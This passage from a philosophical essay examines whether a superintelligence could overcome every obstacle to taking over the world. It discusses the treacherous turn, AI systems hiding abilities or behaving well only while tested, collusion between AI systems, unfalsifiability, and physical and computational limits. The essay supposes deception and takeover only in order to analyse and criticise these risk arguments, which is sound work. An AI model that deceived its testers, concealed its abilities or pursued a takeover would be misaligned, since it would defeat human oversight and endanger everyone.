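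Danaher admits that the comparison with sceptical theism is imperfect. God is maximally powerful and intelligent, whereas a superintelligence merely exceeds us. Belief in God affects nearly everything a person believes, while belief in the treacherous turn affects only her beliefs about AI. The sceptical theist refuses to infer real evil from apparent evil, whereas Bostrom refuses to infer real good from apparent good. If God made everything, then everything we observe is some evidence of his intentions, but we see a boxed AI system only in contrived conditions. Danaher thinks this last difference favours the more alarming conclusion, because we have less evidence of the machine's intentions than of God's.

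The difference in power matters more than he suggests. If a good reason for the fawn's suffering exists, God knows it and can act on it, so the sceptical theist only has to defend the possibility that one exists. For an AI system to get past an obstacle, a way must exist, and the system must also find it and have the means to use it. The sceptical theist's reply is therefore weaker when applied to a machine.

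Pollock's distinction greatly weakens both of Danaher's conclusions. Suppose we think that a new system is as likely to be dangerous as not, and that a safe system would always pass the test. If a dangerous one would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 50% to about 9%. If a dangerous one would always pass, a pass leaves it at 50%. So the treacherous turn can make the test worthless, but it cannot make a pass raise the chance of danger. We therefore need not be suspicious of Watson, because we had almost no reason to think it was secretly a superintelligence before anyone tested it, and a worthless test adds none. In *Some Considerations Concerning CORNEA, Global Skepticism, and Trust*, Boyce defends sceptical theists against the similar charge that they must end up doubting everything, arguing that a few modest and plausible principles are enough to stop the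 doubt from spreading.

The call to shut everything down does not follow from the treacherous turn alone either. Someone who had relied on the tests for reassurance should go back to being as worried as she was before them. She may have been very worried, and with everybody's life at stake, a 5% risk would be enough to justify drastic measures. But her reasons for those measures would be whatever led her to estimate 5% before the tests.

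Bostrom's argument is also better than a bare appeal to superior intelligence, because he gives the machine a motive. A system that wants something its testers would forbid has a reason to behave well while they are watching. Researchers could partly measure how well it could keep up the act by training a system to hide a particular skill and counting how often their tests uncover it. The tests would probably catch a much cleverer system less often, but the results would still be a better guide than the mere possibility of deception.

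### Unseen ways for everyone else

If there are ways that nobody has thought of, some may help the people trying to stop a takeover. There could be a cheap method of detecting an AI system that has copied itself onto stolen computers, or the system could have a fault as simple and fatal as KataGo's mishandling of rings of stones. Other AI systems might notice what the system was doing and object. Very intelligent beings might also treat others decently for some reason that no philosopher has yet found.

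A defender who considers unknown ways for the attacker to succeed, but not unknown ways for the attacker to fail, is ignoring part of what he doesn't know. The philosopher Michael Bergmann is careful on this point in his version of sceptical theism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are representative of all goods, but he does not say that we have good reason to think they are unrepresentative. If we are simply ignorant of what else is possible, our ignorance favours neither side.

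But the two sides may not be equally good at finding unknown attacks and defences. A countermeasure protects nobody until somebody discovers it, and a superintelligence would presumably discover more than people would. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on unknown human countermeasures. It is much weaker if other AI systems of similar ability are on the defending side, since whatever lets one system find an unexpected attack should let another find an unexpected defence. Those systems might not defend us, though, because systems from the same company could share the same faults or prefer to help each other.

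It also matters which side needs more things to go right. A burglar needs only one open window, so the householder has to check them all. In a takeover with many steps, the attacker may be the one who needs every step to work, while the defenders need to disrupt only one. Suppose a plan has six steps, each 90% likely to work if the earlier ones have worked. The whole plan then has about a 53% chance of success. If the defenders find an unexpected way to cut one step's chance to 20%, the plan's chance falls to about 12%. They have to find it in time, which favours an attacker who strikes quickly over one who needs years to build robots and mines.

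Danaher has some sympathy for the hope that intelligence brings virtue, because if there are moral truths, a more intelligent being is more likely to discover them and act on them. Peter Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the same possibility in an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, but they answer that it would not make a system safe in the sense that matters. If nobody knew about the connection before switching the system on, they were gambling, even if it turned out well. This seems right as a rule for deciding whether to switch a system on. But when we estimate the chance of a catastrophe, an unknown reason for the machine to be kind counts just as much as an unknown way for it to kill us.

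### Can anyone predict a smarter system?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that predicting what an AI system will do is a more basic problem than giving it the right goals. We cannot know that its goals agree with ours without knowing what it will tend to do, and its behavior becomes harder to predict as it gets more intelligent. They suspect that the prediction problem may have no solution.

Their main argument starts from the claim that nobody can know for certain how they will decide a question before thinking it through. If a fairly simple procedure could prove whether an AI system will act safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and know the result of its own deliberation before deliberating. They say this is impossible, and conclude that no such procedure exists.

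They concede that this rules out only certainty. Without giving it any thought, a person can be quite confident that she won't have ice cream for dinner. They still doubt that we could make reliable forecasts about a system cleverer than ourselves. One reason is a theorem from 1970, which they take to show that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. A device good enough to control a superintelligence would then be about as complicated as the superintelligence, and just as hard to predict. This seems too pessimistic, because forecasts often need only a very crude model. A cook can predict that a kettle will boil without tracking the water's molecules.

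The usual reply to such doubts appeals to Vingean uncertainty. We can expect AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, to win without being able to predict its next move. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this reply intriguing but fallacious, because it assumes that we know the system's goal. If a system's "goal" is just a summary of what it tends to do, we have to predict its behaviour before we can state the goal. If it acquires its goal in training, we may be wrong about what it has learned. In their example, a robot learns to find a red square in a maze, and its makers think its goal is to solve mazes. When they let it out and it finds some red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to seek red. Programmers would know the goal if they could write it in directly, but nobody can do this for the kinds of system that seem most likely to become generally intelligent.

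This objection is sound against anyone who promises that a system will be safe because its makers gave it a good goal. But we can sometimes predict what a system will do from its goal, and AlphaGo's training and record of wins are good evidence that its goal is to win.

The objection also counts against the strong form. "A smarter system would find a way" is a bold prediction, since it covers obstacles that nobody has yet named. If such systems are unpredictable, we cannot predict that they will succeed. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they must abstain from giving a probability of catastrophe, but a few lines later they say their argument makes catastrophe more likely. The two statements are compatible if the second means that people who were counting on present safety research should now be less confident in it. Unpredictability alone would not justify raising or lowering an estimate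 of the probability of catastrophe.

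## Does the reply make the risk argument impossible to test?

Critics of the smarter-system reply object that it doesn't help distinguish weak obstacles from strong ones. If a defender of the takeover argument would say "a smarter system would find a way" about any obstacle, even one that nothing could overcome, his saying it gives no reason to think that a particular obstacle is weak. Similarly, a reviewer who gives every restaurant five stars tells her readers nothing about any of them. Some of the restaurants may deserve the stars, but readers need other evidence to know which.

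This complaint is correct about the strong form of the reply when the person using it recognises no limits on what a superintelligence could do. But people can test some other parts of the takeover argument.

### An answer to everything

The complaint has a name on LessWrong, where many defenders of the takeover argument write. LessWrong's *Fully General Counterargument* defines the term as an argument that someone can use "to discount any conclusion the arguer does not like". Such an argument mainly harms the person who uses it, because it lets them avoid ever changing their mind.

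Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* gives two examples. He once explained to a man how people who argue well can explain away evidence they dislike. The next time the man disagreed with him, he accused Yudkowsky of being a sophisticated arguer, without pointing to any flaw in his argument. Yudkowsky also told his mother that experts who claim to be 99% sure are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she should apply this to her own opinions too, but she was delighted and said she would use it all the time.

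The strong form works the same way, because a defender can use it without knowing anything about the obstacle. The weak form is less general, because it does not answer a critic who has measured something, such as how long an electrical transformer lasts without maintenance.

Sceptics also have all-purpose answers. In 1935, a sceptic could have said "That's science fiction" to anyone who worried about atomic bombs, because H. G. Wells had already put them in a novel.

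### Newton and the iPhone

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, makes the complaint about future technology in general. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), he imagines handing Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton sees it glow, play church music and display his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. He does not know how it works, so he cannot tell what its limits are. He might think it will run forever, as a prism does, or that it can turn lead into gold.

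Brooks took his name for this mistake from Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. When he doubts that we should fear a machine with general intelligence, people tell him that he does not understand how powerful it will be. "That is not an argument," he writes. Because nobody knows the properties of such a machine, people discussing it can easily slip into assuming it has no limits, and no one can refute a claim about a machine without limits.

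The warning is sound, but Newton would have underestimated the phone as well as overestimated it. Before he saw it, he would hardly have believed that something so small could let him talk to a person in China. Brooks's article has dated in a similar way. He wrote that computers able to label a photograph of people playing Frisbee had "no chance" of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. He was describing the systems of 2017, and chatbots now answer such questions easily.

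Newton could also have discovered some of the phone's limits by experiment. If he had left it on for a couple of days, he would have seen it stop working when the battery ran down, even without knowing any electronics. So Brooks's objection matters most for machines that nobody can yet try out.

### The sufficiently smart compiler

Programmers have their own version of the smarter-system reply. A compiler translates code into instructions for the processor, and a good one also makes the resulting program run faster. When someone complains that a convenient programming language produces slow programs, its admirers sometimes answer that a sufficiently smart compiler would fix this. The answer is true by definition, because a compiler that failed to fix it would not count as sufficiently smart. Programmers now use the phrase "sufficiently smart compiler" mostly as a joke.

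In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting informally estimated how much compilers had sped up programs. He assumed that a modern compiler's optimizations made a typical program about four times as fast, and that researchers had worked on them for about 36 years. On those figures, compilers had doubled the speed of programs once every 18 years, or by about 4% a year, while hardware was doubling in speed roughly every 18 months, or by nearly 60% a year. This became known as Proebsting's law. The calculation is rough and rests on assumed figures, and it leaves out the benefit of letting programmers use more convenient languages. But unlike the phrase "sufficiently smart", it gives a rate of progress, which a programmer with a deadline needs to estimate what compilers will do by then.

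The parallel fails in an important way because a compiler has a much narrower job than a superintelligence would. A compiler must preserve the program's behaviour and usually finish within minutes. A superintelligence could replace the program with a better one or buy a faster computer. The slow progress of compilers is therefore very weak evidence about the progress of AI.

Caution also leads to opposite conclusions in the two cases. A programmer who counts on a smart compiler that never arrives is left with a slow program, so she should plan without it. A safety engineer should plan for the smart system, because the consequences may be much worse if it arrives and nobody has prepared. The compiler joke justifies asking for dates and quantities, but not assuming that the smart system will never come.

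### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the fullest recent case that the risk argument is untestable. They founded Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI systems, and they begin by saying that their critics think this work will destroy the world. Their commercial interest in the answer is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but not to dismiss them.

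Barnett and colleagues criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mostly for what it says about the motives of AI systems, not for the claim that a smarter system would overcome any obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training gives a system strange goals that nobody can predict, and that it will kill us in pursuing them. To believe this, Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about existing systems, not for a demonstration of a hostile superintelligence. They call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

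The book's online appendix does offer some evidence from existing systems. For example, one version of the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users excessively. Barnett and colleagues reply that antisemitism and flattery are human failings, so these cases support the view that AI systems have human-like drives. S.K.'s point-by-point response, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, offers a stranger example, one ChatGPT model's obsession with spirals.

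Barnett and colleagues also note that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. They say Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would "most naturally predict" such plots. This fits poorly with their main complaint, that the theory can't be tested. If the theory predicts plots in today's systems, it is testable and, on their account, had failed by November 2025. If it makes no such prediction, the absence of plots does not count against it. They could reply that the theory used to predict something of the kind and that its defenders changed it afterwards. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their views to new evidence, but admit that the original claims may just have been vague. Settling this would require checking what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote before modern chatbots existed and what it ruled out.

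S.K. argues that nobody should expect plots yet, because no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. That is plausible, but it commits S.K. to expecting different behaviour once models have these abilities. S.K. could turn this into a prediction by specifying which abilities and which behaviour. The prediction would still be hard to test if models can tell when they are being tested, as S.K. believes they probably can.

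### Replies to the charge

One reply is that people can judge an argument by its premises without waiting for its conclusion to come true. In the discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader defends logical reasoning as a valid way to think about dangers that may appear only in very capable systems. Barnett and colleagues reason this way themselves when they argue that evolution is a poor guide to how AI systems turn out, because evolution can alter only an animal's genes, while training alters every connection in a neural network. Another reader answers that training makes those alterations by a rule simple enough to fit into DNA, and the two sides can continue this argument without a superintelligence to observe.

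S.K. says that rejecting the book's case requires believing either that extremely powerful beings are impossible or that it will be easy to give them good goals. But someone may accept that such beings are possible and hard to make safe, and still reject the case because they think an AI system would need decades and a great deal of human help to become one.

Another reply is that some true claims have no safe test. Yudkowsky argued this in 2024, before the Mechanize essay, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue about an investment fund that has always paid its investors back 144% after two years. A sceptic suspects the fund is a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money, and says there may be a 50% chance it will collapse within two years. The fund's spokesman replies that this prediction is unscientific because it fits any outcome, whereas his own prediction of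 another 144% could turn out false.

The sceptic answers with the example of a coin. A single toss has a 50% chance of refuting the theory that the coin always lands heads, but it cannot refute the theory that the coin is fair. The first theory is easier to refute, but that is no reason to believe it. Yudkowsky thinks it is convenient when a belief is easy to refute, but that some true beliefs are not. In his dialogue, the spokesman uses "empiricism" as a fully general counterargument against every warning.

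Still, both of the sceptic's theories can lose support. Each head is twice as likely if the coin always lands heads as it would be if the coin were fair, so ten heads in a row favour the always-heads theory by 1,024 to 1. If the fund has a 50% chance of collapsing every two years, it has only about a 3% chance of lasting ten. An accountant can also test the fund before it collapses by checking where the money is. Years before Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in 2008, the analyst Harry Markopolos told American regulators that Madoff's stated strategy would have required more stock options than existed. Cotra's proposed count of the workers that AI depends on would test the takeover argument in a similar way.

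Defenders also point to successful predictions based on parts of the argument, but a successful prediction deserves little credit if everyone else expected the same thing. In the forum discussion, a reader denies that Yudkowsky's institute deserves credit for foreseeing that AI systems would exploit badly designed rewards. Researchers had seen this in 1998, before the institute existed. They rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

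Bets can show how seriously people take a prediction, but they are awkward when one outcome is the end of the world. Another participant in the discussion says winning would be worthless to him, since everyone would be dead or everything would be abundant. The two sides considered a bet in which the sceptic pays at once and gets back a larger sum around 2035 if life continues as normal. The sceptic expected his investments to grow by 7.5% a year and saw a 25% risk that the other man would not pay, so he calculated he would need at least 2.56 times his money back. A bet on these terms would mostly measure trust and interest rates. A bet on something that will happen sooner, such as whether robots can repair a substation by a given date, would be much more informative.

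### Can a scenario be detailed without being dangerous?

Critics usually want a detailed account of how the catastrophe would happen. Nielsen considers this reasonable but thinks it leads to a dilemma, because people who can imagine a way to kill everyone are wise not to publish it, and any list we wrote would leave out whatever only a superintelligence could think of. He describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make the risk hard to argue for. First, any plan we can describe in detail does not need superhuman intelligence to find. Second, a very convincing argument would probably make people act to prevent the catastrophe. Third, the most direct way to convince people is to describe a concrete path to extinction, which sensible people hesitate to do.

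The paradox about superhuman plans is less serious than it looks. If people could devise a plan that would work, a superintelligence could use it or find a better one, so a convincing human plan would be enough to show that the danger is real. The paradox about prevention affects the record of past warnings more than the strength of new ones. Before the year 2000, for example, engineers warned that many computers would mishandle the new date. Companies spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the warnings were exaggerated, but they can check by looking at what happened to the computers that nobody repaired.

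The worry about publishing dangerous details is serious, and nobody should publish a recipe for a pathogen. But most practical objections to a takeover concern electricity, spare parts, mining and chip factories, and a plan for keeping a power station running without people would not help a terrorist much. A defender of the risk argument could therefore leave out the weapon, assume that everyone is dead, and explain how the system would get through its first five years. The explanation could list the machines it would need, how often they break and what would repair them.

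Nielsen's own example shows how far such detail can go. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they gave him reasons rather than asking him to trust a physicist's intuition. As Nielsen tells it, they explained which materials would split and why, how this could lead to an explosion, how German trade policy was relevant, and what American institutions should do. They had no finished bomb design, and Roosevelt did not need one. Szilard was able to be this specific while also urging other physicists to keep their results secret.

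If even the outline of a plan is dangerous, a defender can show it in confidence to a few specialists and let them publish a verdict. Outsiders then have to trust the specialists, which is a real drawback, but they would at least know that somebody competent had looked for flaws. This doesn't work for a plan that no human has thought of. A defender who relies on such a plan has no details to withhold, so he can't claim that publishing them would be dangerous.

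### Who has to prove what?

Each side tends to think the other has the burden of proof. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a forum post written in reply to the Mechanize essay, describes the stalemate. Optimists say people have made every earlier technology safe by trying it and fixing what went wrong, so anyone who expects AI to be different must show why. Pessimists say it is obviously dangerous to build something more powerful than all of humanity that may have different goals, so the builders must show it is safe. The post agrees that the pessimists' theory is hard to falsify but accepts that it may be true anyway, and suggests that most people's estimates simply reflect what they believed at the start.

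Nielsen similarly suspects that those starting beliefs come from people's professions. He thinks physicists and chemists have learned how much power can be hidden in ordinary matter, while economists have learned about scarcity and have less sense of what physics might allow. If he is right, each profession will find its own starting point natural and expect the other to prove its case.

The stalemate is easier to resolve if we ask what the proof is meant to justify. A stationmaster who finds an abandoned suitcase clears the platform, although he knows that nearly all such suitcases contain clothes. He needs very little evidence to do this, because it causes little disruption and a bomb could kill many people. He would need far more evidence to announce that the suitcase probably contained a bomb, or to close the railway for a year.

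The same reasoning applies to precautions against AI. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, r the share of that risk which a precaution would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens and C the cost of the precaution. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss a thousand times the cost of a precaution, and the precaution would halve the risk. The precaution is then worth taking whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%, so even someone who is 99% sure that there will be no catastrophe should support it.

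"You cannot rule it out" establishes only that p is more than zero, and it could still be one in a billion. To justify even a minor precaution, a defender needs some reason to think p is above the threshold. To justify a drastic one, such as stopping AI development everywhere, the defender may need to show much more, and has to consider what the precaution itself could cause. S.K. says nobody should build a superintelligence with a 20% chance of committing genocide, even if it would otherwise bring about a utopia. Most people would probably agree, but the 20% is an assumption in the example, and optimists and pessimists disagree about whether the true figure is anywhere near it.

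### Naming the obstacle in advance

LessWrong's *Empiricism* quotes a maxim that both sides could use: "Do not ask which beliefs to profess, but which experiences to anticipate." Before discussing the power stations again, the defender should write down an obstacle he would accept as real for a system with specified abilities and a specified amount of time. He might write that a system without capable robots could not keep a national grid running for five years after everyone had died. If he cannot name any obstacle, no matter how few tools or how little time the system has, he is treating it as omnipotent.

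He should also write down an observation that would make him less confident. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance that AI systems will be able to run a grid without people by 2040. If they will, he thinks there is a 50% chance that robots will maintain one substation for a year, with no human on the site, by the end of 2032. If they won't, he thinks the chance is 10%. If the robots succeed, he should raise his 60% estimate to about 88%. If they have not succeeded by the end of 2032, he should lower it to about 45%.

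A defender may object that no warning signs will appear, because the system will hide its abilities until it is ready to use them. This view is consistent, but a defender who holds it cannot also cite early signs as evidence for the risk. If a chatbot's threats would raise his confidence, a long period without threats has to lower it, at least slightly.

The critic also has to write down in advance what would change her mind. If robots running one substation for a year would not, she should say now whether ten substations or a whole city would, and for how long. Otherwise, once the robots have done that, she will be tempted to say that she had always meant the whole grid.

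## What do physics and mathematics rule out at any level of intelligence?

Physics and mathematics set some hard limits that hold at every level of intelligence. A defender who agrees to name in advance an obstacle he would accept as real is safest naming one of these. For instance, no machine can run forever without a supply of energy, and hardly anyone on either side disputes this. But a hard limit often rules out only one method of reaching a goal, while the critic who cites it wants to rule out the goal itself. Chemical reagents cannot turn lead into gold, but physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have done it by knocking three protons out of the lead nucleus, though they made only trillionths of a gram.

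### Guessing a key

Suppose a system wants to read an encrypted file and plans to try every possible key. A 256-bit key is a string of 256 zeros and ones, so there are 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains the reason in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The laws of motion never take two different starting states to the same final state. So when a computer resets a bit to 0, whatever it was before, the difference between the two possible starting states has to survive somewhere, either in another part of the memory or in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

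Empty space has a temperature of about 3 kelvin, and erasing one bit at that temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^−23 joules. The figures in the table are for a computer that erases only one bit for each key it tries.

| Key length | Possible keys | Minimum energy at 3 kelvin | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^16 joules (2.7 terawatt-hours) | Under an hour of the world's electricity |
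| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | 3 × 10^54 joules | 28 billion times the Sun's lifetime output |

Bruce Schneier made this argument famous among programmers in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. He calculated that the energy of a typical supernova, excluding its neutrinos, would be only enough to run a counter through every value of a 219-bit number. He concluded that nobody would guess 256-bit keys until computers "are built from something other than matter and occupy something other than space".

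The energy bound does not protect 128-bit keys, since the world could easily spare 2.7 terawatt-hours. Those keys are safe from guessing because real computers use far more energy than Landauer's minimum and need many operations to test each key. A machine that tested 10^21 keys a second would take about 11 billion years to try them all. These are practical limits that better machines could reduce.

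The 256-bit calculation is also incomplete. In a message to a cryptography mailing list, Goldberg (2001) objected that Schneier had ignored reversible computing. Landauer's minimum applies only when a computer loses information. A NOT operation loses none, because you can work out its input from its output. An AND operation that outputs 0 does lose information, because three different pairs of inputs give that result. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only operations that lose no information, so in principle it could search the keys without using Landauer's minimum energy for each one. In practice it would make errors, and Lloyd points out that removing them takes energy.

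Physicists and philosophers still disagree about Landauer's principle. Much of the argument concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that creates a temperature difference without doing work by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. The usual explanation for why the demon must fail is that it has to erase its records of the molecules, which increases entropy. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the increase to making the records instead. The demon fails on both accounts, so the disagreement gives no reason to expect a source of free energy.

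A quantum computer would need fewer steps. Using an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996, it could find one key among N in about 0.8 × √N steps. For a 256-bit key, that is 2.7 × 10^38 steps, nearly as many as an ordinary search for a 128-bit key. For a 128-bit key, it is 1.4 × 10^19 steps, which would take about 460,000 years at a million steps a second. Splitting the work among a million quantum computers would cut the time only a thousandfold, to 460 years, because each machine's time falls with the square root of its share of the keys. Computer scientists have proved that no quantum method can do much better than Grover's if the only way to check a key is to try it.

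That condition matters because a cipher may have a flaw that lets an attacker skip most of the keys. Triple DES, which banks used for decades, has 168-bit keys, so trying every key would take 2^168 steps, but a known attack takes only about 2^112. Landauer's principle limits brute-force search, but a more intelligent attacker might find a flaw that makes such a search unnecessary.

The attacker may not need the key. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen describes how the American National Security Agency gets round good ciphers, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The agency has intercepted computers in the post and planted bugs in them, tapped private cables between data centres, and obtained keys through court orders. Similarly, a system could take over a general's phone and read his messages before he encrypted them.

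But if the owner of a file has destroyed every copy of the key and no unencrypted copy exists, the system has nobody to bribe and no phone to take over. If the cipher also has no flaw, the energy bound comes close to ruling out reading the file at all. A one-time pad imposes a stricter, mathematical limit. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. Every ten-letter text then fits an intercepted ten-letter message equally well, including ATTACKDAWN and RETREATNOW. If the key is gone, no amount of thinking will recover the message, because nothing in the intercepted letters shows which text was sent.

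### The fastest possible computer

The speed of light would prevent a system on earth from steering a robot on Mars away from a cliff in time, because a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to get there. The system could still explore Mars by installing a copy of itself in the robot and letting the copy steer. A signal takes only about 67 milliseconds to travel round to the far side of the earth, which is shorter than a human's reaction time, and this delay would hardly affect a takeover.

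Lloyd also works out the greatest speed at which a computer could run. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, and every logical operation requires such a change. This gives

maximum operations per second = 2E / (π × ħ)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc^2, or 9 × 10^16 joules, so a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors would not raise the total, because it would also divide the energy among them.

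Lloyd does not claim that anyone will reach this limit. To use all its memory, his "ultimate laptop" would have to turn all its matter into energy, and would then resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the Sun's power output. He also describes a less extreme machine, which stores a bit on each nucleus of a kilogram of ordinary matter and performs about 10^40 operations a second.

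Today's best AI chips perform roughly 10^16 arithmetic operations a second. Even counting the many logical operations in each of these, Lloyd's machine of ordinary matter would be more than 10^20 times as fast. We cannot use a limit this distant to determine whether a system with a thousand or a million times today's computing power could take over the world.

The limit does rule out plans that depend on checking every possibility. Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter in the universe could have performed about 10^120 operations since the beginning of time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that there are about as many possible games of chess. No machine will ever choose its moves by examining all of them, but Leela, running on an ordinary computer, plays far better than any human by examining a tiny selection of promising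 lines. The stamp collector could likewise consider only promising messages instead of every possible one, though it might then miss the best one.

Lloyd's figures also partly answer the objection that reversible computing could avoid the heat limit in the key calculation. A computer with the mass of the earth that performed 10^40 operations a second per kilogram, and needed a thousand operations to test a key, would take about 60 million years to try all the 256-bit keys, even if it gave off no heat.

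### What no program can do

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that some tasks are impossible for a computer, however much time and memory it has. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a checker could always answer correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

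This blocks a goal as well as a method, because no possible program would meet the description. But the goal is unusual. A checker that can sometimes answer "don't know" can be right about many programs. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour, and an engineer who needs to be certain can write the program in a restricted style that makes a proof possible.

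Similar reasoning shows that no program can recognise every possible computer virus without raising false alarms. Neither a superintelligence nor the people defending a power station against it could write such a program. The theorem does not settle which side would be better at finding the viruses that the other actually writes.

### Hard problems and good enough answers

Critics more often appeal to complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. There are 181,440 routes round ten cities. With 82 cities there are more than 10^120, so even a computer made of the whole universe could not have checked them all. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method of solving every case exactly would also give a fast method for every problem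 whose solutions are easy to check. Most specialists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

According to *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, the conjecture, if true, holds for every possible reasoner, including a superintelligence. Planning, scheduling and simulation all involve searches that grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A smarter system may use better shortcuts, but it cannot change how hard the problem is.

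Ramez Naam, from whom Pinker took the microprocessor example, applies this argument to machines that improve themselves. He says that chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s but still struggle to model molecules, because the computation required grows so steeply with the size of the molecule. Designing minds may be similar. If the difficulty of designing a mind increases with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as that team. The successor would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so the self-improvement would stop.

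*Complexity no Bar to AI* answers that the machine could equal its own intelligence just by copying itself, and that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing power, although a capable system could acquire more. Naam's rule would also have limited the human team to building an AI no more intelligent than themselves. If the team did better by taking longer or using more computers, the AI could do the same.

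Gwern also answers more generally that NP-hardness concerns exact solutions to the worst cases, which people solving practical problems seldom need. They can accept an approximation. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. They can also rely on typical cases being easier than the worst ones, and researchers have found exact shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities. Or they can change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot can follow barcodes on the floor if it can't find its way by sight as well as a person does.

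Gwern also quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who says that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent".

This argument is convincing against the claim that complexity makes superintelligence harmless, but it undersells complexity theory. A commenter on *complexity no bar to ai or why computational complexity*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, thinks complexity is a decent guide to practical difficulty, especially for approximate answers to average cases. For some problems, even approximation is hard. Suppose a planner has a long list of conditions, each with three ways of satisfying it. Making the planner's choices by coin toss will satisfy seven-eighths of the conditions on average.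 If P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than that on every list, even when all the conditions can be met at once.

Ciphers show why each way around a hard problem should be considered separately. Approximation does not help the attacker, because a key with 255 correct bits out of 256 decrypts the file into gibberish. Waiting for an easy case does not help either, because cryptographers design a good cipher so that a randomly chosen key is hard to find. The attacker's remaining option is to change the problem, for instance by planting a bug in the computer. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, recommends computational hardness as a more reliable basis than "intelligence" for judging what AI can do. That is good advice if one first settles which problem the system has to solve and whether a rough answer would do.

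Critics also sometimes cite the "no free lunch" theorem. If you average over all possible problems and give each the same weight, no method of learning does better than any other. Suppose a program has seen nine tosses of a coin and has to predict the tenth. Only two sequences of ten tosses begin with those nine, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so every method of prediction is right half the time. Kevin Kelly, a writer for Wired, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel use a looser version of this idea to argue that a mind good at everything must lose to specialists.

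The theorem does not support that conclusion, because a machine would face the problems of our world, where the past is a guide to the future, rather than an even mixture of all conceivable problems. Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, warns students against confusing "no algorithm is universally best" with "no better algorithm exists for my problem". *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, concedes that no mind could solve every conceivable problem. It argues that a machine could still far outdo us at the tasks that matter for controlling the world, partly because human brains must also do much that the machine could skip, such as keeping a body alive and getting on with a group.

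### Laws that nobody has discovered

A defender might reply that physics is unfinished and that a superintelligence could discover something that removes a hard limit. The physicist Sean Carroll gives a strong reason to doubt that this would help much, which is that we already completely understand the laws underlying everyday physics. He made this claim in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010) and set out the full argument in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021).

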